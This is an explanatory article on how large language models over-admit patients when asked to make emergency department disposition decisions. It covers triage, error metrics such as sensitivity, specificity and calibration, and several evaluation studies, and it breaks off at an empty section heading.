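# Over-admission by large language models in emergency department disposition decisions

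## How emergency departments decide who is admitted, and how prediction errors are counted

An emergency visit ends with a disposition, which is the doctor's decision to send the patient home, keep them for observation, or admit them to a ward or intensive care. Researchers have begun asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make this decision. The models often choose admission for patients whom doctors sent home, an error called over-admission. How much this error matters depends on how a hospital would use the model's answer, and how large it appears depends on which decisions the researcher counts as correct.

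A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model the patient's details and a question, but no examples of earlier patients and how their visits ended.

### One patient's visit

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a test of a small medical prediction model, describes a fictional 67-year-old man who arrives by ambulance, short of breath. His temperature is 100.9°F (38.3°C), his pulse 118, his breathing rate 24 a minute, his blood oxygen 91% and his blood pressure 96/58. He has been to the emergency department three times in the past year and was admitted on two of those visits.

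The breathless man first meets a triage nurse, who quickly sorts new arrivals by urgency. In 94% of US emergency departments, nurses do this with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through the steps in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is rated 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is rated 2. The man's record lists him as a 2 because he doesn't need a breathing tube immediately but could get worse quickly.

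For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need more are level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two, and tablets, crutches and simple dressings do not count. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen level below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level. Overtriage means rating a patient's need for urgent care too high, and undertriage means rating it too low.

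A patient's Emergency Severity Index level describes how urgent their condition is on arrival, not whether they will be admitted. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), 69 of the 129 children whom physicians rated level 2 went home. The level also goes out of date. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that the index was not designed to track a patient's condition after a doctor or other provider has seen them.

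After triage, patients wait if every treatment bed is full, and diagnostic work usually starts only once they have a bed (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026, *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*). The breathless man might get a chest X-ray, blood tests, oxygen, antibiotics and fluids, and a doctor would come back later to see whether the treatment has helped. Suppose the X-ray shows pneumonia. If his blood pressure keeps falling despite the fluids, he goes to intensive care. If he is stable but still needs oxygen, he goes to a ward. If he improves quickly, the doctor might keep him for observation, a short stay in which staff monitor him and repeat tests before deciding whether to admit him. A fitter man with the same X-ray and normal oxygen levels might go home with a prescription. The department usually requests a hospital bed only after the doctor has decided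 to admit, and the patient stays in the emergency department until the bed is ready, a wait known as boarding.

### What doctors weigh besides the illness

Clinicians decide clear cases by how severe the illness is. In less clear cases, they also weigh social, economic and administrative factors, according to *How to think like an emergency care provider* (2020). *Factors associated with low-acuity hospital admissions in a public safety-net setting* (Panahpour Eslami, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) examines such cases at a public hospital in Seattle. There, a hospital physician takes every call from the emergency department requesting a general medical bed. At the end of the shift, the physician records how far the medical problem alone justified admission and which other factors contributed. The options on the form include homelessness, substance use, physical and cognitive limitations, having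 no family or caregiver to help, having no outpatient medical care, and rejection by a nursing facility. Most of these would not appear in a list of vital signs and blood results.

Medical and social reasons for admission are hard to separate in frail patients. Hospital staff sometimes label an older person who has suddenly stopped managing at home a "failure to cope", and *Impact of Acute Functional Decline on Frailty and Mortality* (2026) argues that such labels misdescribe frail people who are ill. Admitting these patients is not always safer than sending them home. *Revisits, Readmission, and Mortality From Emergency Department Admissions for Older Adults* (2025) weighs the risks of discharge against the loss of strength, infections and delirium that a hospital stay can cause.

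Disposition also depends on the patient's wishes and the hospital's resources. *Characterizing Emergency Department Disposition Conversations for Persons Living With Dementia* (2024) treats shared decision-making as the ideal when both admission and discharge are reasonable. In *Healthcare professionals' perspectives of the management of people with palliative care needs* (2023), staff at a UK hospital mentioned the wishes of patients and families, the four-hour limit on waits, and whether a bed was free. When no bed was free, patients went home unless they could not manage there.

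### Prediction and recommendation

Two patients with the same illness can end up in different places, so "will this patient be admitted?" and "should this patient be admitted?" are different questions. Answering the first means predicting what the doctors at this hospital will do on this night, while answering the second means giving advice. Lee and colleagues posed the first kind of question, "will this visit end with the patient admitted to the hospital?"

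An accurate forecast of who will be admitted can be bad advice about who should be. If a hospital regularly admits homeless patients on Saturday nights because the shelters are full, an accurate model will predict those admissions, but its accuracy is not evidence that the patients needed inpatient medical care. A model may also recommend admission on sound medical grounds for someone whom the doctor sent home because the ward was full, and a researcher who compares the two decisions will mark the model wrong. *Factors Associated with Hospital Admission Decisions in Hematologic Emergency Department Patients* (2026) presents its statistical model as a description of admission decisions, not of objective adverse outcomes. *Development of a Triage-Level Predictive Model for Hospitalization in the Emergency Department* (2026) proposes no cut-off for admission because hospitals differ in how crowded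 their wards are and in what care patients can get outside.

Admission forecasts are most useful early in the visit, for planning beds. In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) worked with bed planners at a London teaching hospital to build a forecasting system. The planners cared more about the total number of admissions than about any one patient. Ten patients who each have a 30% chance of admission, for example, will need about three beds on average. The forecast can improve during the visit as blood results and specialist consultations are added to a record that starts with details such as age and mode of arrival, and King and colleagues trained twelve separate models for successive points in the visit. Cheng and colleagues propose that the department use such totals to request beds in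 advance without assigning them to named patients, so an overestimate would leave a prepared bed empty for a while.

Advice to admit or discharge belongs near the end of the visit, when a mistake affects a particular patient. In *Multimodal Clinical Benchmark for Emergency Care (MC-BEC)*, Chen, Kansal and colleagues (2023) call disposition a "summative clinical decision", one based on everything learned during the visit. The record used to test a model at this stage may already contain the answer. For example, an order for a consultation with the admitting team reveals the decision, so Chen and colleagues remove such entries. Tests of triage have a related problem. *From Triage to Discharge*, a survey of language technology in emergency care by Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), points out that researchers typically give the model notes containing information that the nurse did not yet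 have.

To mark an answer right or wrong, researchers need a reference standard, the decision or outcome that counts as correct. They usually use what the treating doctors did, which is exactly right for judging a forecast of that decision but works for judging advice only as far as the doctors were right. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) widens the standard to catch discharges that may have been mistakes. It also counts patients as having needed admission if they were sent home, came back within 30 days for any reason and then needed a bed. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which deals with gastrointestinal bleeding, treats the doctor's decision as another prediction, correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to have an adverse outcome or sent home one who did not. Under this standard, however, a patient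 who did well because of treatment on the ward can look just like one who never needed admission.

Researchers also choose which dispositions are possible answers. Lee and colleagues use yes or no for one test and six dispositions for another, including transfer, death and leaving before the visit is complete. When the only options are admission and discharge, observation stays must be counted as one or the other. Panahpour Eslami and colleagues count them as admissions. Counting them as discharges would produce more over-admission from the same set of answers.

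### Counting the errors in 100 patients

Imagine 100 patients, of whom the doctors admitted 30 and discharged 70. A model, as imaginary as the patients, gives an answer for each.

| | Doctors admitted | Doctors discharged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer: admit | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Model's answer: discharge | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients for whom the model also predicts admission, here 30 out of 30, or 100%. Specificity is the share of discharged patients for whom the model also predicts discharge, here 28 out of 70, or 40%. The other 42 discharged patients, shown in the upper middle cell, are the over-admissions, which sensitivity does not count. Some researchers call the same errors under-discharge, because the model predicted 28 discharges when there were 70.

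The base rate is the share of all patients the doctors admitted, 30%. The predicted admission rate is the share the model would admit, 72%. Comparing the two is the quickest way to see whether a model admits too many or too few patients, but equal rates are weak evidence that it is right about individual patients. Suppose doctors admit 30 of 100 patients. A model that also admits 30, but only 15 of the same ones, matches the base rate exactly yet sends home half of the patients the doctors admitted.

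Positive predictive value is the share of the model's admit answers that match an admission, here 30 out of 72, or 42%. A doctor should expect to disagree with most of this model's advice to admit. All 28 of its discharge answers were right, a negative predictive value of 100%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 58% in the table. It follows from the other figures:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

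The base rate is in the formula, so accuracy changes with the mix of patients even when the model treats each kind of patient exactly as before. So does positive predictive value. Keep the sensitivity at 100% and the specificity at 40%, and vary only how many patients in 100 the doctors admitted:

| Base rate | Predicted admission rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Accuracy of sending everyone home |
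|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 16% | 46% | 90% |
| 30% | 72% | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 80% | 63% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 87% | 88% | 20% |

The model's accuracy is very high among very sick patients, but in a quiet department it is far lower than that of a rule that sends everyone home. A model that scores 70% on a test set with equal numbers of admitted and discharged patients would score 58% in the imaginary department. The last column illustrates a general problem with accuracy. When most patients go home, anyone who nearly always predicts discharge scores well while missing the people who need a bed. Accuracy also counts a missed intensive care patient the same as an unnecessary night on a ward.

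Admission rates in real departments differ this much. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Factors for Hospital Admissions Among Emergency Department Patients*, report a rate of 29.8% for one Singapore hospital in 2019, close to the rate in the invented table. The rate in the paediatric sample was 4.3%. At the Ontario hospital that Armstrong and colleagues studied, 16,022 of 134,891 visits led to admission, or about 12%. The rate is 13.7% under their wider definition, which includes the patients who came back.

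So far the model has only recommended whether to admit. Many models can instead give a probability that the patient needs admission, and a person then has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which the recommendation becomes admit. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary admission. Suppose the model's answers in the first table came from probabilities of 90% for each of the 30 admitted patients, 70% for the 42 over-admitted ones and 20% for the remaining 28, with a threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold to 80% would eliminate every error.

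Discrimination, the ability to rank patients by need regardless of the threshold, makes this possible. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The imaginary model has an AUROC of 1 despite its 42 over-admissions. Real models rank patients less perfectly, but they too can have a high AUROC and still over-admit many patients.

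Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. Of patients given a 30% chance of admission, about 30% should be admitted. The imaginary model is badly calibrated. It gave 42 people a 70% chance, which should have meant about 29 admissions, but none of them were admitted. Its probabilities add up to 62 admissions where 30 took place, so a bed planner who relied on them would prepare about twice the beds needed. As Lee and colleagues note, a model can rank patients correctly and still give probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, a fault that recalibration on local patients can often reduce. Conversely, a model that gave all 100 patients a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell one patient from another.

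Researchers need a probability from the model to adjust the threshold or check calibration. Lee and colleagues compute one from the model's internal scores for each answer option, and researchers can also ask a chatbot to state a percentage. If the model returns only the word "admit" or "discharge", they have only counts like those in the first table.

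## Tests on hospital records with a simple choice to admit or discharge

*Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) was a large early test of chatbots as admission advisers. It drew on 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. For each visit, the model received only the history and physical examination from the emergency physician's first note and was asked whether the patient should be admitted. The reference standard was whether the treating doctors admitted the patient.

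The researchers built a balanced sample of 10,000 visits, half of which ended in admission, and a realistic sample of 1,000 visits that kept the hospital's usual mix of admissions and discharges. A resident physician with two years of postgraduate training in general medicine read the same extracts for every visit in the realistic sample and answered the same question.

### A thousand visits in San Francisco

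Doctors had admitted 238 of the 1,000 patients. With a plain prompt, GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for 805, including 237 of the 238 whom doctors had admitted (a sensitivity of almost 100%) and 568 of the 762 whom they had sent home (a specificity of 25%). GPT-3.5-turbo recommended admission for 951 patients.

Williams and colleagues then changed the prompt in stages. An instruction to suggest admission only "if absolutely required" cut GPT-4-turbo's recommended admissions from 805 to 680 and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 951 to 748. When the researchers also allowed the model to explain its answer, GPT-4-turbo's total fell to 649. This was its best result, with a specificity of 45% and six admitted patients missed, but the model still recommended nearly three admissions for every one that took place. Adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase meant to make a model reason before it answers, raised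 the total to 693.

The resident recommended admission for 230 patients, close to the 238 who had been admitted, but often chose different people from the treating doctors. The resident's list included 79 patients who had gone home and left out 87 who had been admitted. The resident was 83% accurate, compared with 58% for GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt. Sending every patient home would have been 76% accurate.

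The resident also seems to have adjusted to the mix of patients, and the models did not. In a balanced set of 200 visits, the resident recommended admission for 99 patients where doctors had admitted 100. The resident's specificity was 74% in that set and 90% in the realistic sample, a difference too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4-turbo's specificity with the plain prompt barely changed, at 22% in the set of 200, 24% in the balanced 10,000 and 25% in the realistic sample. A person who reads hundreds of notes can get a sense of how many patients are seriously ill, or may already know roughly how many a hospital admits. The model judged each note separately, and the prompt did not give the department's admission rate.

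### The same model on scans and antibiotics

Williams and colleagues also asked the models whether each patient needed a scan or X-ray, and whether the patient needed antibiotics. The table shows the number of yes answers in each realistic sample of 1,000 patients.

| | Admission | Scan or X-ray | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the treating doctors did | 238 | 630 | 172 |
| Resident | 230 | 636 | 238 |
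| GPT-3.5-turbo, plain prompt | 951 | 933 | 804 |
| GPT-4-turbo, plain prompt | 805 | 750 | 223 |
| GPT-4-turbo, "only if absolutely required" | 680 | 631 | 187 |
| GPT-4-turbo, explanation also allowed | 649 | 593 | 160 |

GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to nearly everything, but GPT-4-turbo did not. With the stricter wording, GPT-4-turbo's total was almost exactly right for scans and close for antibiotics. With the plain prompt, it missed 66 of the 172 patients who received antibiotics, and it missed 90 when it could explain its answers. General caution therefore cannot explain its 680 admissions under the same stricter wording. Something about the admission question pushed the answers towards yes, and Williams and colleagues did not investigate what.

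In the paper's headline comparison, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy averaged over the three questions was 8 percentage points below the resident's. This average obscures a larger gap on admission, where the model was 25 points below the resident. Its accuracy on antibiotics was 5 points above the resident's.

### Seven models in Thessaloniki

Results for later models are more mixed. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. A systematic review by Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, lists the study's admission results as about 75% sensitivity and 76% specificity, but these figures are for only one of the seven models, Anthropic's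 Claude Sonnet 4. They would be a great improvement on GPT-4-turbo's results.

The models received less patient information than those tested in San Francisco. Each was given the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the triage physician had recorded them. In a single prompt, the same for every model, Nedos and colleagues asked for an Emergency Severity Index level, one of 15 clinics to refer the patient to, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient needed admission. They discarded answers in the wrong format, which made up 2.1% to 9.6% of the total, depending on the model.

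Alibaba's Qwen 3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3.1 clearly over-admitted. Qwen 3 had a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 57%, and Nedos and colleagues report the same figures for Grok 4. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 each made three to five times as many false admissions as missed admissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 also over-admitted, but only slightly.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant made the opposite error. Its sensitivity was below 25% and its specificity about 85%, so it would have sent home more than three quarters of the patients whom doctors admitted. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. One passage describes a dangerous lean towards missed admissions and another describes some of the most balanced errors in the study, but neither describes over-admission.

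Nedos and colleagues do not state the base rate, but their statistics imply that doctors admitted about 28% of patients. That rate reproduces both Claude Sonnet 4's reported agreement with the doctors and the imbalance between Qwen 3's two kinds of error. Applied to 100 typical patients, of whom doctors admitted 28, it gives these approximate results:

- Qwen 3 would admit 53, including 31 whom doctors sent home.
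- Claude Sonnet 4 would admit 38, including 17 whom doctors sent home, and would miss 7 of the 28.
- GPT-5 Instant would admit fewer than 18, including 11 whom doctors sent home, and would miss at least 21 of the 28.

Claude Sonnet 4 has the most similar error rates for patients whom doctors admitted and those they discharged. It still wrongly admits more than twice as many patients as it wrongly discharges, because doctors discharged more patients than they admitted. GPT-5 Instant admits too few patients overall, and doctors discharged most of those it admits. It agrees with the doctors only slightly more often than expected by chance.

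A model can also be cautious about urgency but not about admission, so evidence that it overtriages doesn't show that it will over-admit. On average, all seven models, including GPT-5 Instant, rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

### Older and newer models on the same patients

The San Francisco and Thessaloniki tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the models' ages. *TIR-EC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2026) offers a better comparison because it tested models released between 2024 and 2026 on the same task. Its records come from MC-MED, a dataset of 118,385 adult emergency visits at Stanford. The model started with details such as age, chief complaint and vital signs at triage. It could then request up to 12 more items, including blood results, scan reports and the orders placed so far, except those that would reveal an admission. One, two or four hours after arrival,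 the model had to state the probability that the visit would end in admission, with observation stays counted as admissions.

The paper gives sensitivity and positive predictive value but not specificity. Dividing sensitivity by positive predictive value gives the number of predicted admissions per actual admission. A result of 1 means the predicted and actual totals are equal.

Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, has a ratio of predicted to actual admissions of 1.66. Four models from 2026 have ratios much closer to 1: Grok 4.6 (1.20), Claude Opus 5 (1.16), Gemini 3.7 Flash (1.01) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.86). GPT-5.6 Sol predicted fewer admissions than took place, and it missed 28% of the patients whom doctors admitted. However, MiniMax M2.7, also from 2026, has a ratio of 1.68, about the same as Llama's.

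Models trained for medicine also over-admitted patients. The ratio was 1.44 for MedGemma-27B and about 2 for two smaller medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and m1-7B. Hu and colleagues found that medical models generally ranked patients less accurately than general-purpose models of similar size.

These ratios depend on the probability threshold for predicting admission. Hu and colleagues do not state the threshold they used in the final test, although their training method treats 50% as the threshold. XGBoost, a conventional statistical method that the researchers trained on earlier visits from the same dataset, also overpredicts admission, with a ratio of 1.35.

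Even GPT-5.6 Sol over-admitted some patients. Hu and colleagues describe an older woman with a broken ankle, a low haemoglobin level and otherwise stable findings. The model predicted admission, apparently because of the fracture and the one abnormal blood result, but she went home.

As in San Francisco, the direction of error depended on the question. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to predict which patients would soon deteriorate and which discharged patients would return to the emergency department within days. It identified only 14% of the patients who deteriorated and 2% of those who returned. A hospital that tested the model only on these tasks would conclude that it needed to be much more cautious.

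### Studies that report only how well a model ranks patients

Some recent studies don't report enough to tell whether a model over-admits. Lee and colleagues tested MedJev, the small medical model that gave the breathless man described earlier a 92% chance of admission, on real triage records from one US academic hospital where doctors admitted 37.9% of patients. Its AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.809 for XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 local patients. Lee and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity for this task.

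The researchers report a calibration error of 0.147 for admission, which means that MedJev's probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average. This measure ignores direction, so the probabilities could have been too high or too low. For deaths in hospital, MedJev predicted an average risk of 31%, while 2.6% of patients died, but no such comparison is available for admission. An adjustment fitted to local patients reduced the admission error to 0.041 without changing the ranking.

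When MedJev had to choose among six dispositions instead of giving a probability, it was right 62.6% of the time. Answering "home" for everyone would have scored about 57%.

*AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for its basic language model on 250 patients. Among patients whom doctors discharged, the model's admission scores formed a second, smaller cluster at 6, which the researchers interpret as a slight bias towards admission.

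### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that report enough data to show whether models admit too many or too few patients. The Thessaloniki ratios use the implied base rate of 28%. The missing Stanford specificities can be estimated from the results for m1-7B, which predicted 2.05 times as many admissions as took place. Since a model can admit at most 100% of patients, the base rate is at most about 49%, which sets a minimum specificity for every other model tested on the same cases.

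| Study and base rate | Model or reader | Predicted admissions per actual admission | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 24% | GPT-3.5-turbo, plain prompt | 4.0 | 100% | 6% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, plain prompt | 3.4 | 100% | 25% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, best prompt | 2.7 | 97% | 45% |
| | Resident | 1.0 | 63% | 90% |
| Nedos and colleagues, about 28% | Qwen 3 | 1.9 | 79% | 57% |
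| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.4 | 75% | 76% |
| | GPT-5 Instant | under 0.7 | under 25% | 85% |
| Hu and colleagues, at most 49% | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7 | 94% | at least 30% |
| | MiniMax M2.7 | 1.7 | 97% | at least 31% |
| | Grok 4.6 | 1.2 | 88% | at least 69% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 1.2 | 83% | at least 68% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0 | 79% | at least 79% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 72% | at least 86% |

Patient mix explains part of the difference in the ratios of predicted to actual admissions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-turbo predicted 1.75 admissions for each actual one on the balanced San Francisco sample and 3.4 on the realistic sample, although its specificity was practically the same. Llama's ratio was 1.7 at Stanford, where up to half the patients were admitted, so it may over-admit as strongly as GPT-4-turbo. Specificity is a fairer basis for comparison, but it also depends on which patients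 were discharged. Thessaloniki's records included children and people with eye, ear and throat complaints, while San Francisco's included only adults. Patients with plainly minor problems are easier to send home correctly, but how much this helped the models in Thessaloniki is unknown.

Changing the prompt wording raised GPT-4-turbo's specificity from 25% to 45%, but wording cannot explain the differences among the seven models in Thessaloniki, which all received the same prompt. The kind of question may matter more. Williams and colleagues asked whether the patient *should* be admitted, and Nedos and colleagues asked whether admission was required. Hu and colleagues asked whether the patient *would* be admitted, so some of the improvement at Stanford may come from asking an easier question. None of the three studies tested both kinds of question on the same model and patients.

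Differences in input do not easily explain the differences in specificity. Claude Sonnet 4 had less information about each patient than GPT-4-turbo, yet its specificity was much higher. The resident in San Francisco had the same text as GPT-4-turbo and reached a specificity of 90%. More information can even make over-admission worse. In *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation*, GPT-4o's specificity fell from 56% to 21% as the researchers added clinical detail.

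**The choice of model** has the strongest support. At Stanford, every model was given the same question, patients and records, yet the ratios ranged from 0.86 to about 2. In Thessaloniki, with the same prompt, one model admitted nearly twice as many patients as the doctors did, while another missed most of those who needed admission. Newer models from the largest companies over-admit much less than GPT-4-turbo did, but the results for MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5 Instant show that a hospital cannot infer a model's behaviour from its release date and would have to test the exact version it planned to use.

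### What agreement with doctors can establish

All these studies score the model against doctors' past decisions, but doctors do not always agree. In the San Francisco study, an attending emergency physician reviewed a tenth of the realistic sample and agreed with the resident 79% of the time. A model that disagrees with the treating doctor about one patient in five is therefore not necessarily worse than a second doctor.

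Some disagreements with the treating doctors' decisions arise because those doctors knew more than the record showed. Williams and colleagues point out that a scan ordered after the first examination may have revealed an unexpected reason to admit. This probably accounts for some of the 87 admitted patients whom the resident missed. GPT-4-turbo worked from the same incomplete record but tended to admit uncertain patients, whereas the resident tended to discharge them.

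GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for 568 patients whom doctors discharged, and a rough estimate suggests that few of them needed it. In Ontario, Armstrong and colleagues used a wider reference standard that also counted patients who came back and then needed a bed. This reclassified about 2% of the patients whom doctors had not admitted. If the same share applied in San Francisco, about 16 of the 762 discharged patients would have needed admission. Even if GPT-4-turbo had identified all 16, more than 550 over-admissions would remain. The estimate relies on data from another hospital and misses people who became ill at home without returning, but such cases would have to be very common to justify most of the model's recommendations.

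Hu and colleagues warn that disposition records also reflect local practice and resources, so even close agreement with them has limits. Researchers would need to follow patients' outcomes to find out whether the model's decision or the recorded one was better for them. Mohamed and colleagues found no prospective studies or randomised trials among the 14 studies they reviewed, most of which tested conventional prediction methods rather than language models.

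No doctor in these tests saw the model's answer before deciding, so GPT-4-turbo's 568 over-admissions are disagreements with the recorded decisions rather than actual admissions. The number of extra patients admitted would have depended on how often doctors followed the model's advice.

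## Whether fuller patient information reduces over-admission

The treating doctors had more information about their patients than the models received. Admission is a reasonable choice when it is unclear whether a patient would be safe at home, so models may over-admit simply because they receive too little information. If so, a model that receives more of the record should correctly recommend discharge for more patients.

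The San Francisco resident over-admitted far less than GPT-4-turbo from the same text, which is some evidence against the idea that fuller patient information reduces over-admission. But a resident can fill the gaps in a short note from experience with similar patients, and a model may depend more on what the note contains. Asking one model about the same patients several times, with more information each time, would test the idea directly.

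### One group of patients, three amounts of information

*Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* took this approach at a large teaching hospital in Türkiye, using an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The patients came to the emergency department between November 2024 and February 2025 with lung problems serious enough for the emergency doctor to order a chest CT scan and call a lung specialist. The researchers began with 509 lung specialist consultations and excluded patients who had also seen other specialists, had no CT scan or had incomplete data. They also excluded 47 patients with a blood clot in the lung, because the hospital automatically admits all patients with that condition.

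That left 221 patients with an average age of 68, most of whom had pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or both. Doctors admitted 153 to a ward and 20 to intensive care, and sent 48 home.

In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the most appropriate disposition for each patient from the same three options. They asked three times, in separate sessions, so that no answer could influence another:

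- At the first stage, GPT-4o received the patient's age, sex, blood oxygen level and use of oxygen at home, plus a blood gas test, which measures acidity and carbon dioxide among other things.
- At the second stage, the researchers added four laboratory results: white blood cell count, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), and urea and creatinine, which reflect kidney function.
- At the third stage, they added a summary of the CT report.

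| | Home | Ward | Intensive care | Correct discharges, of 48 | Admitted patients missed, of 173 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 48 | 153 | 20 | | |
| GPT-4o, first stage | 67 | 98 | 56 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, with laboratory results | 42 | 128 | 51 | 18 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, with CT summary as well | 24 | 149 | 48 | 10 | 14 |

GPT-4o chose admission more often as it received more information, the opposite of what would be expected if lack of information caused over-admission. It chose admission for 154 patients at the first stage, fewer than the 173 whom doctors admitted, then for 179 with the laboratory results and 197 with the CT summary. From the first stage to the third, sensitivity rose from 76.9% to 91.9%, and correct discharges fell from 27 to 10. At the third stage, GPT-4o would have admitted 38 of the 48 patients who went home, or 79%, although the figure given in the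 paper's discussion is about 70%.

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the three stages (72.4%, 75.6% and 76.5%). Between the first and third stages, GPT-4o gained 26 correct admissions but lost 17 correct discharges, and these opposite changes left a net improvement of only 9 patients in 221. The loss of correct discharges is too large to put down to chance. Even if the final 10 correct discharges were all different patients from the original 27, which is the least favourable assumption, a standard paired test gives a probability below 1% for a drop this size.

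Admitting every patient would have been 78.3% accurate, which is better than GPT-4o at any stage. GPT-4o chose admission more often at later stages, but its advice to discharge did not become more reliable. At the first stage, doctors had sent home 40% of the patients for whom GPT-4o chose discharge. At the third stage, the figure was 42%, and the hospital had admitted 14 of the 24 patients GPT-4o would have discharged.

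With the extra information, GPT-4o chose intensive care slightly less often as the stages went on, though still for more than twice as many patients as the doctors did. Ward admissions accounted for all of the growth in admissions, and by the third stage their total almost matched the doctors'. GPT-4o seems to have moved towards the most common and least extreme answer, admitting patients who could have gone home, rather than rating every patient as sicker.

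### Why more results led to more admissions

After the researchers added the four laboratory results, GPT-4o admitted 25 more patients, including 9 more of those whom doctors had sent home. These results should have made little difference, because none of them differed significantly between the patients who went home, to a ward or to intensive care. The values that did differ significantly (blood oxygen, acidity and carbon dioxide) were already in the first prompt.

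A likely explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that almost everyone in this group had abnormal results. The median C-reactive protein among patients who went home was 29.5 mg/L, well above the normal range. About 70% of all the patients had pneumonia, so most CT summaries would have described an abnormality. An abnormal result distinguishes these patients from healthy people, but the doctor has to decide which of many people with infected lungs need a bed. A model that counts each abnormality as a further reason to admit will recommend admitting more patients as it is given more test results. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the same kind of error at Stanford, where it predicted admission for the woman with a broken ankle and one abnormal blood result.

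This explanation also limits how far the finding applies. In an ordinary emergency department, many tests come back normal, and a normal scan might lead a model to recommend sending a patient home. Patients whose doctors have already ordered a CT scan and called a specialist are a poor group for testing this.

GPT-4o still lacked some of the most useful information. Its oxygen readings were taken at triage, before treatment. Eight of the 48 patients who went home had arrived with a level below 80%, and GPT-4o recommended admitting all eight at every stage. Admission is sensible advice for someone whose oxygen is that low. The doctors presumably saw these patients improve, or knew that a low reading was usual for them. The prompts contained no later oxygen reading, breathing rate, blood pressure or description of how the patient looked after treatment. The study shows that more test results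 can increase over-admission, but a repeat oxygen reading after an hour of treatment might have had the opposite effect.

### The patients who came back

GPT-4o might have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the doctors. The researchers therefore checked how many of the patients whom doctors sent home, but GPT-4o would have kept, returned to the emergency department within 14 days. At the first stage, 5 of 21 (24%) returned, compared with 9 of 30 (30%) at the second and 11 of 38 (29%) at the third. They suggest that GPT-4o may have picked up risks that doctors did not prioritise.

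These rates mean little without the return rate for the other discharged patients, whom GPT-4o would also have sent home. If 29% of them also came back, GPT-4o could not tell who would return. The paper does not give this rate, but its counts can be used to calculate a minimum. GPT-4o assessed the same 48 discharged patients at every stage, and the third-stage result shows that at least 11 of them came back. At the first stage, only 5 of those 11 were among the 21 patients whom GPT-4o would have kept, so at least 6 were among the other 27, a return rate of at least 22%. With the first prompt, patients whom GPT-4o would have kept therefore returned at most slightly more often than those it would have sent home, and perhaps less often.

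Only 10 patients remain for comparison at the third stage, too few for a firm conclusion. Even if none of them returned, such a split would occur by chance about one time in 20.

The paper also estimates that three or four extra admissions would include one patient who later returned. Admitting patients at random from the 48 who were discharged would do almost as well, since at least one in 4.4 of them returned.

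A return visit is also weak evidence that the discharge was unsafe. People with COPD have repeated flare-ups, and a patient may come back with a new problem or because a doctor told them to return if symptoms persisted. The hospital's records did not consistently show whether the returning patients needed admission, and the study cannot show whether admitting them the first time would have prevented the second visit.

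### Longer records in San Francisco

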